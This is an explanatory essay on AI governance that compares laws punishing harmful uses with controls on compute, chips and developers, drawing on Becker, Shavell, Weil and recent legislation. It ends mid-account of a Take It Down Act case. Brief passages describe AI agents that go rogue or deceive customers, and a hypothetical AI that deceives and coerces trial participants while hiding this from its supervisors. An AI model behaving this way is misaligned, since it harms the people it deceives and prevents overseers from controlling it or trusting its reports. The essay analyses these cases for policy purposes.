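# Laws against harmful uses of AI compared with controls on compute and supply chains

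## Punishing the act or controlling the inputs

A government that wants to stop people from using artificial intelligence to cause mass harm can write two kinds of law. A use-based rule forbids or punishes particular uses of AI and does not regulate how anyone builds it. An upstream control regulates something a person needs before the harmful act, such as specialised chips, a data centre, access to an AI model or the laboratory materials for a weapon. Most countries already have some of both. People disagree about how much each can protect against dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities, in areas such as hacking or weapons development, that could help someone cause mass harm.

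### One poison and six places to intervene

In 2021 two researchers changed MegaSyn, a machine-learning program that proposes molecules for new drugs, so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, the program produced a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, as Anderljung and Hazell recount in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023).

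A list of molecules on a laptop harms nobody. But suppose that someone who wants to kill works from such a list, makes one of the compounds and releases it in a crowded building. The law could have intervened at six places:

1. The chip sale. A state can require a licence to buy or export powerful processors. Here that would have achieved nothing, since a six-year-old laptop did the work.
2. Training. A state can set conditions on building a model, for example on what data goes into it.
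3. Access to the model. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, block outputs above some level of toxicity, approve exceptions for people who study antidotes, and log who asked for what.
4. Other materials. Companies that synthesise chemicals can screen their orders, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts many of the ingredients.
5. The act. Criminal law forbids making and releasing the poison, and usually the attempt as well.
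6. The aftermath. Police look for the culprit, courts punish, and legislators change the rules for the next case.

Upstream controls can apply to the chips, the training, access to the AI and the materials. Use-based rules apply to the release and what follows it. For this crime, Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on chemicals and synthesis probably matter more than any control on the AI.

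### How developers make and run a model

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. In training, chips process an enormous quantity of text, images or other data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. A developer does this once for each model, at great expense. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

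Inference uses most of the world's AI compute in total because people ask so many questions, but training one model takes far more compute than answering one question with it. This matters to legislators because a large training run is an industrial operation that is easy to notice, whereas a single copy of the finished model can run on fairly modest equipment almost anywhere.

The choice between punishing the act and controlling the inputs matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's oversight. Filters and logs work while the developer holds the only copy. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, sometimes easily. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code switched off the safety filter. Governments cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded by passing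 a later law on access.

### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse Chain in which someone gains a capability, misuses it and causes harm, and others then respond. The capability includes the AI and whatever else the plan requires. Society can therefore change who has which capabilities, reduce the harm while it spreads, or respond afterwards. A measure at the start of the chain can be useful without blocking anything. For example, if a developer can trace a text back to the account that generated it, the police have a suspect even though the criminal still got the text.

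The paper defends restrictions on capabilities but starts from the view that it is generally better to act late in the chain leading to harm, when more information is available. A question about the best ways to break into a network could come from a thief or from the company's own security staff, and the developer often cannot tell which. The police know much more after a break-in. Restrictions at the start of the chain have to work without that information, so they tend to restrict innocent users too.

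Three conditions strengthen the case for restricting a capability anyway.

One reason to control inputs is that interventions at other stages fail. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. They are difficult to defend against, and deterring their use by threatening retaliation risks escalation, so states try to keep them from spreading. Anderljung and Hazell explain the American restrictions on chip sales to China similarly, because Washington has little power over what happens after the chips arrive.

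The second is that the harm is large. It may be large relative to the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app for removing clothes from pictures of people, whose complete loss would not matter. Or it may be large in absolute terms, which justifies spending a lot of money on a precise control even for a technology that does more good than harm.

The third is that a targeted restriction exists, but often none does. For example, a filter against spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim, would have to distinguish that message from an ordinary marketing email, and the two can look the same.

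### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell give the comparison a formula. Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they score a measure by multiplying two ratios:

Score = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

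The paper's text defines the Targetedness Ratio as the inverse of its equation, with lost use in the numerator. The equation is the version to follow, because a higher score then means a better measure.

If a model has one misuse for every 10,000 uses, and each misuse is 2,000 times as harmful as a use is valuable, the Value Ratio is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2. Misuse then destroys a fifth of the value that use creates. If a filter and a ban both completely stop whatever they catch, the last fraction is 1 for each. A filter that stops 90% of misuse and 1% of use has a Targetedness Ratio of 90 and a score of 0.2 × 90 = 18. A ban that stops 90% of misuse but also 60% of use has a Targetedness Ratio of 1.5 and a score of 0.3. A measure prevents more harm than the value it blocks only when its score is above 1, as the filter's is here.

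The same arithmetic shows when a blunt measure becomes worthwhile. The filter breaks even when a misuse is about 111 times as harmful as a use is valuable, and the ban breaks even at about 6,700 times. The ban's threshold is hard to reach for image fakes or fraud. It may be easy to reach for a chemical attack, but nobody has good numbers for how often such attacks occur, and a score based on a guessed Value Ratio is also a guess.

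The score also leaves out how much misuse remains. A very cautious filter that stopped 10% of misuse and 0.05% of use would score 40, more than double the first filter's score, while letting through 90% of misuse. Where a single successful misuse would be a catastrophe, the remaining harm matters more than the ratio.

### Why compute attracts regulators

A state that acts early can choose which input to control: data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) choose compute because of four properties.

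Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with enough power and cooling to run them. The paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the size that leading developers use existed in 2023. Satellite images reveal most such buildings, though an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial site. Satellites can't show what the chips are being used for, so a regulator needs reports from the operator, but the operator's customers have a legitimate interest in privacy.

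Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can cut off a user. A chip that is busy with one person's work is also unavailable for another's. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because, once published, they cost almost nothing to copy. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips and testing their speed, which nobody can do with talent. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports the research group's estimate that the world total exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice that of New York City. Epoch AI worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates, so outsiders can gauge the total stock from public documents.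 Locating a particular chip is much harder, and smugglers have taken advantage of this.

Finally, very few firms make it, and that property strengthens the other three.

Sastry and colleagues also give a reason for acting before a model exists, which is that training is the last stage at which the capability is still in one known place. Copies of a finished model are hard to find, and thieves can steal the weights even if the developer never published them. A rule on deployment then has to reach people who don't intend to obey it.

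All this applies only to capabilities that need a lot of compute, and MegaSyn did not need much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, also needed little by today's standards. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the longer paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2's developers used fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the compute behind a model like GPT-4. A limit low enough to cover dangerous models of that size would also cover many harmless ones. They also warn that control over compute can concentrate power and threaten civil liberties. They acknowledge that several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and that readers may therefore reasonably suspect a bias towards the interests of AI developers.

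### The chip supply chain

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. The supply chain from chip factories to AI models has several chokepoints.

Data centres are the part of the supply chain nearest the user. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many AI developers rent compute from companies like these, which makes the providers a possible target for regulation.

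Nvidia leads the design of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, at over 90%. That figure excludes the different types of chip that Google and Amazon design for themselves, but Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's products make up most of the world's AI compute.

Nvidia designs its chips but contracts out their manufacture, mostly to the Taiwanese firm TSMC. TSMC had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, including simple ones for household electronics, so they understate TSMC's position in advanced AI chips, of which it makes the large majority. Its most modern production lines for AI processors had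 no spare capacity that quarter, and customers it turns away have few alternatives.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and feeds it data quickly. Three firms supply it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The order may already have changed, since the investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The order hardly matters to a regulator as long as there are only three suppliers. The Chinese firm CXMT, which is not one of the three, raised its share of the wider market for working memory from 4% to 10% in a year.

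The supply chain is narrowest at lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype of an EUV light source and promised a commercial version within three to five years. The prototype performs far below what a factory needs, and experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

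China has come further with the previous generation, deep ultraviolet. A source told The Straits Times that China has begun mass-producing its own immersion machines of this type, for delivery to major Chinese chipmakers in 2026 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Some analysts think a chipmaker could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. If they are right, ASML's monopoly makes independence expensive for China but does not rule it out.

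These companies are based in several jurisdictions, so export controls work best when the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States all apply them. Such controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons.

### Six questions for any rule

A criminal statute and a chip licence have little in common as legal texts, but the same questions bear on both.

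1. Who must obey? A rule on EUV machines binds one manufacturer. A rule on the use of AI binds everyone who has access to a model.
2. Does anyone notice a breach? A poison attack is obvious at once, whereas the theft of a model's weights may leave few signs.
3. Can the state reach the offender? Criminal groups and hostile governments are the people a legislator most wants to stop, and legal penalties constrain them least. A penalty deters only those who expect to pay it.
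4. Can anyone undo the harm? Courts can order a fraudster to repay the money. Heim and colleagues see the best case for acting in advance where the damage is so large that no one could compensate for it afterwards.
5. What lawful use does the rule cost? The Misuse-Use Tradeoff gives a way to count this, if somebody has the numbers.
6. How long does the rule keep working? Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and countries cut off from a product have a reason to learn to make it. A law against poisoning people does not go out of date in that way, though the police may find it harder to enforce as more people acquire the means.

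## The proposal to regulate AI use and leave development alone

Some people who build AI or invest in it think governments should rely on use-based rules and let developers train whatever models they like. A long tradition of technology law supports their position, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to impose much of their programme on the American states.

### The case for regulating use

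In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues against a proposal to set safety standards for the most capable models and license their development. He says that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would have to bar the public from the model itself and let people use it only through a narrow service. The few companies with full access would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that supervise them. Howard would rather punish people for what they do with a model. In his view, a model only calculates numbers, so developing one cannot be harmful.

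He also thought limits on training compute would be impossible to enforce, because volunteers around the world could pool the processors in their gaming computers. But he suggested one kind of upstream control, which was to secure sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. He considered this a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers.

Perault (2025) argues from legal history in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups. Congress put no obligations on the developers of TCP/IP, the protocol that connects computers on the internet, but people who broke the law online were still liable. Similarly, if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the courts punish the attacker, and legislatures don't regulate how hammers are made.

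Perault adds that existing law already covers most of the harm. Fraud is illegal whether or not it involves AI, and civil rights and consumer protection laws apply in the same way. Prosecutors may lack the technical training to build such cases, and agencies may need better ways to share information, so he would spend public money on both. Where existing law has a gap, a legislature can create a new offence, as Congress did in the Take It Down Act on intimate images. Prosecutors have already won a first conviction under that act.

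His other main argument is that complicated rules on model development would hurt competition, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to them and a startup can't. If the rules drive startups out, consumers will have fewer AI products to choose from. A venture capital firm has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument could still be right.

The history is selective, since American regulators also license nuclear power plants and approve medicines before anyone may sell them. Whether a powerful AI model should be regulated like a hammer or like a reactor depends on how much harm a single misuse can do. Perault's AI examples are fraud, discrimination and intimate images, and he does not discuss weapons.

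### Conduct and context

The same act can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, and a rule on the technology canneasily distinguish the two. The policy analyst Dean Ball gives an example in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional published the day OpenAI released the model. In OpenAI's demonstration, an employee pointed his phone's camera at his own face and asked the model to guess his mood. The European Union's AI Act forbids using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A teacher may lawfully guess a pupil's mood from his face, and Ball sees no obvious reason why ChatGPT's doing so should be illegal.

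Ball therefore distinguishes two policies that are both called regulating use. One is to write a rule for each application of AI, such as in classrooms, insurance or policing, as the EU has done. The other, which he prefers, is to forbid harmful conduct whatever the technology, and to amend the law when AI makes a new crime possible. Standards of conduct change slowly, so legislators can write them down without predicting what AI will do next. Rules for each application may also place a heavy burden on honest users of AI, which a murder statute does not.

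### California's SB 1047

The disagreement became a legislative fight in 2024, when both houses of the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe its two main parts in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing their models and reducing the risk of "critical harms", which meant certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had a legal duty to take reasonable care against such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages if they failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill also required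 developers to be able to turn off any model under their direct control.

*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that the harms legislators had in mind included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly resisted the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave two reasons for his veto that may support different policies. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, which favours rules on use. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A legislator who took that warning seriously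 might well regulate more models.

The warning was reasonable. In the same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside the bill.

### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration published the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations to Congress. Three of them would bind the states:

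- States should not regulate AI development.
- They should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI.
- They should not penalise developers when a third party breaks the law with their models.

States would keep their general laws, such as those against fraud and child abuse, and could enforce them against both developers and users. This is close to Ball's law of conduct.

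The White House justifies the first recommendation on the grounds that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. This reasoning supports federal regulation of development at least as much as it supports no regulation. But the White House also asks Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and to leave the work to existing agencies and industry-led standards. For dangerous capabilities, it recommends only that national security agencies acquire the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models and plan for any concerns in consultation with developers.

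None of this is law. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, call it a wish list rather than statutory text in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Later in 2026, members of Congress put forward bills that would instead create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI. Cooper and colleagues compare the framework's recommendation on third parties with the 2005 statute that protects gun manufacturers from lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. If AI developers had similar protection, preventing misuse would depend almost entirely on the threat of punishing users.

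### When the threat of punishment works

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected punishment exceed its expected gain. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that criminals weigh costs and benefits as other people do. A person commits a crime if its expected utility is higher than what he could get by spending his time on something else. Becker writes the expected utility as

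EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the gain from the crime, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the offender places on an outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − p × f. If honest alternatives would bring him nothing extra, the threat deters him when

p × f > Y

If a crime brings in $50,000 and carries a 1% chance of punishment, the sanction has to cost the offender more than $50,000 ÷ 0.01, or $5 million, to deter him. Few criminals could pay a fine that large, so the state has to use prison. Becker calculates the cost of prison to an offender by adding the earnings he loses to the value he places on his freedom. Someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid each year in prison would have to face a sentence of over 50 years, or longer if he cares less about the distant future. If the police could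 raise the chance of punishment to 10%, a little over five years would be enough.

In this formula, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the sentence, but real offenders seem to react more to the probability. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States where this was usually true. The survey *Economics of Criminal Behaviour* likewise reports that in most studies the probability of punishment deters crime, and its severity does so to a lesser degree. Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very harsh. So legislators can't make up for weak policing with longer sentences, and Perault is right to ask for money for enforcement.

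Becker looked for the amount of enforcement that minimises the total loss from crime, enforcement and punishment. Because police, courts and prisons are expensive, that amount still leaves some crime. This approach is sensible for burglary or fraud, but much less reassuring when a single offence could kill thousands of people.

### When to regulate beforehand

Civil liability also works through incentives, with damages in place of prison. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984, identifies four considerations that decide whether a state should make people pay for accidents afterwards or regulate their safety beforehand:

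1. Knowledge. If the people who run a risky activity understand it better than the authorities do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
2. Ability to pay. Someone who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm he causes, has too little reason to be careful.
3. Escape from suit. The same is true of someone whom victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they cannot trace the harm to him.
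4. Administrative cost. A court has work to do only after an accident, whereas an inspector has to visit the safe factories too.

In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the second and third considerations become a formula. A company spends x on precautions, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. For society the best x is the one that minimises x + p(x) × h. But the company minimises

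x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the probability that victims sue and y is the company's assets. It cannot lose more than it owns, so the formula takes whichever is smaller, h or y.

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, the company owns $10 million, and the chance of a lawsuit is one half. The company then expects an accident to cost it $5 million, or 0.5% of the harm, and chooses its precautions based on that amount.

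Courts can correct for a low q by raising damages. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the rule that damages should equal the harm divided by q, here $2 billion. The correction is useless against this company because it has only $10 million. Shavell lists other responses to judgment-proof injurers. The state can make someone with control over the injurer pay, require minimum assets from anyone who enters a dangerous business, regulate safety, or threaten criminal punishment.

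In the model, the regulator knows the average risk but not each company's, so he sets one standard for all. Relatively safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. Shavell finds that regulation beats liability when q or y is low enough, or when the companies are similar enough. Combining the two is usually best, with a somewhat looser standard than regulation alone would need, because the fear of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to do more than the minimum. If q or y is very low, however, liability adds nothing.

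For dangerous capabilities, the ability to pay seems the most important of the four factors. Almost no individuals and few companies could compensate the victims of a biological attack. Knowledge is the best argument on the other side, because AI developers understand their models better than any government agency does.

### Offenders whom punishment does not stop

Becker's condition fails for dangerous capabilities in several ways.

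The probability of punishment, p, is the product of the probabilities of detection, identification, arrest and conviction. If the police notice half of all attacks, identify the attacker in a fifth of those, and can arrest one in ten of the people they identify, then p is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%, even if every trial ends in a conviction. The probability is much smaller for an attacker who lives in a country that will not extradite him. If p is one in 10,000, the $50,000 crime would need a sanction worth $500 million, which no court can impose on an ordinary person.

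There is also a ceiling on f, since a person can lose only his money, his freedom and his life. Someone who values the result of the crime above all of these, such as a terrorist who expects to die in his own attack, will go ahead even if he is certain to be punished. Government hackers, by contrast, may face little risk at home because their employer protects them.

The number of users also matters. PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, a guide by a group that campaigns against the development of more powerful AI, ranks rules on use as the weakest of four kinds because they depend on potentially millions of users obeying them. The ranking does not account for the burden each kind of rule places on honest users, which is Howard and Perault's main concern. But suppose that a million people had access to a model that could help them make a weapon, and that one in 100,000 of them wanted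 to. A law that deterred nine of those ten people would be a great success by the normal standards of criminal justice, but there would still be one attack.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. If he is right, the law has to prevent these catastrophes, because no penalty can repair the damage afterwards.

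Finally, there may be no guilty user. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through many steps with little supervision. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht expects some agents to go rogue, some to act for many people at once, and some to follow instructions so vague that nobody clearly chose the result. The more autonomous an agent is, the harder it is to hold anyone responsible for what it does. A fraud statute normally requires a person who intended to deceive, but if an agent deceives a customer on its own initiative, its user may not have intended or expected it.

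Ball and Ramakrishnan trace the problem to training. A tendency to deceive people, for instance, would develop during training, and users would generally struggle to detect it and might even be deceived themselves. Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful is therefore hard to defend for systems that act on their own. Cooper and colleagues note that the White House framework lacks detail on AI that acts under limited human control.

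Leicht concludes that policy should aim at inputs, by which he means AI companies as well as data, compute and models. He accepts that this would allow some scams and other crimes that narrower rules might have prevented. Ordinary criminal law could still deal with many of those, so the two approaches are more compatible than he suggests.

### Crimes before the harm

Defenders of use-based rules can answer that criminal law applies before anyone is killed, since attempted murder and conspiracy to murder are both crimes. An attempt generally requires intent and a real step towards the crime, while a conspiracy requires an agreement with at least one other person. The police can therefore arrest a would-be poisoner while he is still buying his ingredients. Prison also keeps him from trying again while he is there, whether or not the sentence deters anyone else.

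This is a good answer for plots that the police hear about, but it doesn't help them discover plots. Conspirators can be caught because they talk to each other, and one of them may turn informer. Someone who gets expertise from an AI model needs fewer accomplices, and asking a model for help is not a conspiracy. That person may leave traces in the developer's logs if the model runs on its servers, but not if they run an open-weight model at home. The earlier the police want to step in, the more they depend on records kept by suppliers, such as the model's developer.

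### Making developers pay

Liability can also change how AI is developed if developers are the ones who have to pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the economic idea of an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. AI companies create risks for everyone but bear only part of them. If the law makes them pay for the whole risk, they have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

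It would be difficult to collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or destroyed the courts. Weil proposes charging for that risk in advance, through punitive damages for smaller harms that could easily have been much worse.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in ordinary damages. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which the court divides among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

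Under Shavell's rule for offenders who escape suit, even a $2 billion award may be too small. The company creates the $2 billion risk whenever it deploys such a system, but it pays only if a smaller accident exposes the danger and the victims win. If that happens one time in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion to give the company the right incentive. Many developers would again be judgment-proof at that level.

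Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them greatly exceed ordinary damages. In his example they are 200 times as large. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. He replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury that has seen how a system failed is better informed than a regulator who has to guess beforehand.

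He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy its system. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and prior regulation. The insurance requirement also partly solves the problem of y in Shavell's formula. According to Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave in February 2026, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), his framework still includes insurance and punitive damages, along with strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful.

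Leicht, following Ball, objects to strict liability on the ground that developers cannot foresee in detail what an autonomous system will do. A penalty they cannot avoid might stop them from deploying useful systems. Weil would answer that a company that cannot reduce a large risk should perhaps not take it. How far they disagree in practice depends on how controllable the systems are, and Weil himself says nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

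Weil's proposal works badly if disasters come without smaller accidents first. It would also do little to restrain foreign developers unless their countries agree to enforce American judgments, and a company may be unable to protect its models from a hostile state's hackers however much it stands to lose. Weil thinks a company could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of an open-weight model it had published. But if the publication merely helped foreign competitors and so pushed other companies to take more risks, no court would hold the publisher responsible.

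The White House's recommendation on third parties would block states from penalizing developers in the terrorist case. Supporters of use-based rules who want this protection therefore give up one of the better replies to the objection that punishment comes too late.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that rules on use are lighter than rules on development. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things such as jobs, loans, insurance or education. Small businesses would have been exempt as users, but not as developers or distributors.

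The bill defined "decision" so broadly that the term could include small steps before the final decision. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Even drafting a job description with a language model could have counted. Developers would also have lost business, because some customers would have stopped using AI to avoid the paperwork. A rule on the largest models, by contrast, applies to a handful of companies and not to their customers.

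This is a strong objection to writing a rule for every application, but it has little force against laws on conduct of the kind Ball defended a year earlier. A law against fraud, for example, doesn't require people to file impact assessments to show that they aren't committing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that criminal law already covers many misuses of AI, but they argue that neither criminal law nor paperwork for users deals with the risks specific to the most advanced systems.

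Their alternative is to regulate the companies that develop those systems. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States are at the frontier, so Perault's startups would be exempt. Requirements could range from regular reports on new capabilities and the tests companies have run to government inspections like those of nuclear power plants.

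A company's spending changes less abruptly than its technology, so legislators would not have to keep revising the threshold. They would also not have to define what counts as a new model when developers constantly modify and combine old ones. A rule on the company can also cover dangers outside any particular model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a rival state that steals a better training method.

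A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few firms are involved that the trick would be easy to spot.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers well behind the leaders. MegaSyn, the program that proposed toxic molecules, shows how cheap some of these capabilities can be. A $1 billion threshold would not cover a developer working at that scale, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. They recommend heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, because strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement.

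## The Take It Down Act and AI-made intimate images

Free or cheap AI tools can turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude picture of the person in it. Congress responded with a use-based rule, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which became law on 19 May 2025. The Act bans publishing such pictures and requires websites to remove them. Perault cites it as an example of a legislature filling a gap in existing law. There are now enough cases to see how well it works.

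### The offence

The Act makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery". This means an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone has made or altered with software, and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published the image online without the victim's consent;
- the victim had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
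- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant meant to cause harm by publishing it, or did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. When the victim is under 18, prosecutors have to prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime. The Act leaves child pornography to older statutes, under which courts impose much longer sentences.

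Making a forgery without showing it to anyone is not an offence under the Act. Sending it to one person may not be an offence either, because the Act does not define "publish". *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that a court could read the word to mean distribution to the public. The Act may also not cover crude fakes, because a reasonable person can tell they are not real. As image models improve, more fakes will be realistic enough to meet the Act's definition of a forgery.

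### The duty to remove images

Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must make reasonable efforts to find and delete known identical copies too. The request must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a statement that the person did not consent.

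The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The FTC (2026) says its chairman wrote to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and other large companies shortly before the deadline. Companies that break the rule risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, and victims can report them on a new government website, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Experts interviewed by CyberScoop questioned whether the agency has the resources to enforce the rule and whether it will make enforcement a priority.

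This part of the Act puts lawful speech most at risk. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the removal procedure may cover more content than the criminal offence does. For example, the person requesting removal does not have to show harm, and the procedure has no exception for matters of public concern. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is protected from lawsuits, while one that keeps an unlawful picture online may have to pay $53,088. Cautious platforms will therefore delete some pictures they could lawfully have kept.

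It is uncertain whether the removal duty covers AI-made images. The Congressional Research Service notes that the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", whereas the criminal provisions create separate offences for those depictions and for digital forgeries. But the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the broader reading seems more likely to prevail.

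### The first conviction

The journalist Peter Beck reports in the newsletter Court Watch that James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, began harassing women he had dated in December 2024. One of the women received violent voicemails and nude images of herself from unknown numbers. Some of the images were photographs she had taken, and she could tell that others were made with AI because they looked glossy and the body was not hers.

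After almost two weeks she went to the police in Hilliard, Ohio. Strahler had been posing as a sympathetic friend and had offered to leave his phone on so that she could always reach him. The police questioned him two days after her complaint, and by their account he admitted sending the messages. They arrested him on a municipal charge, and a protection order barred him from contacting her.

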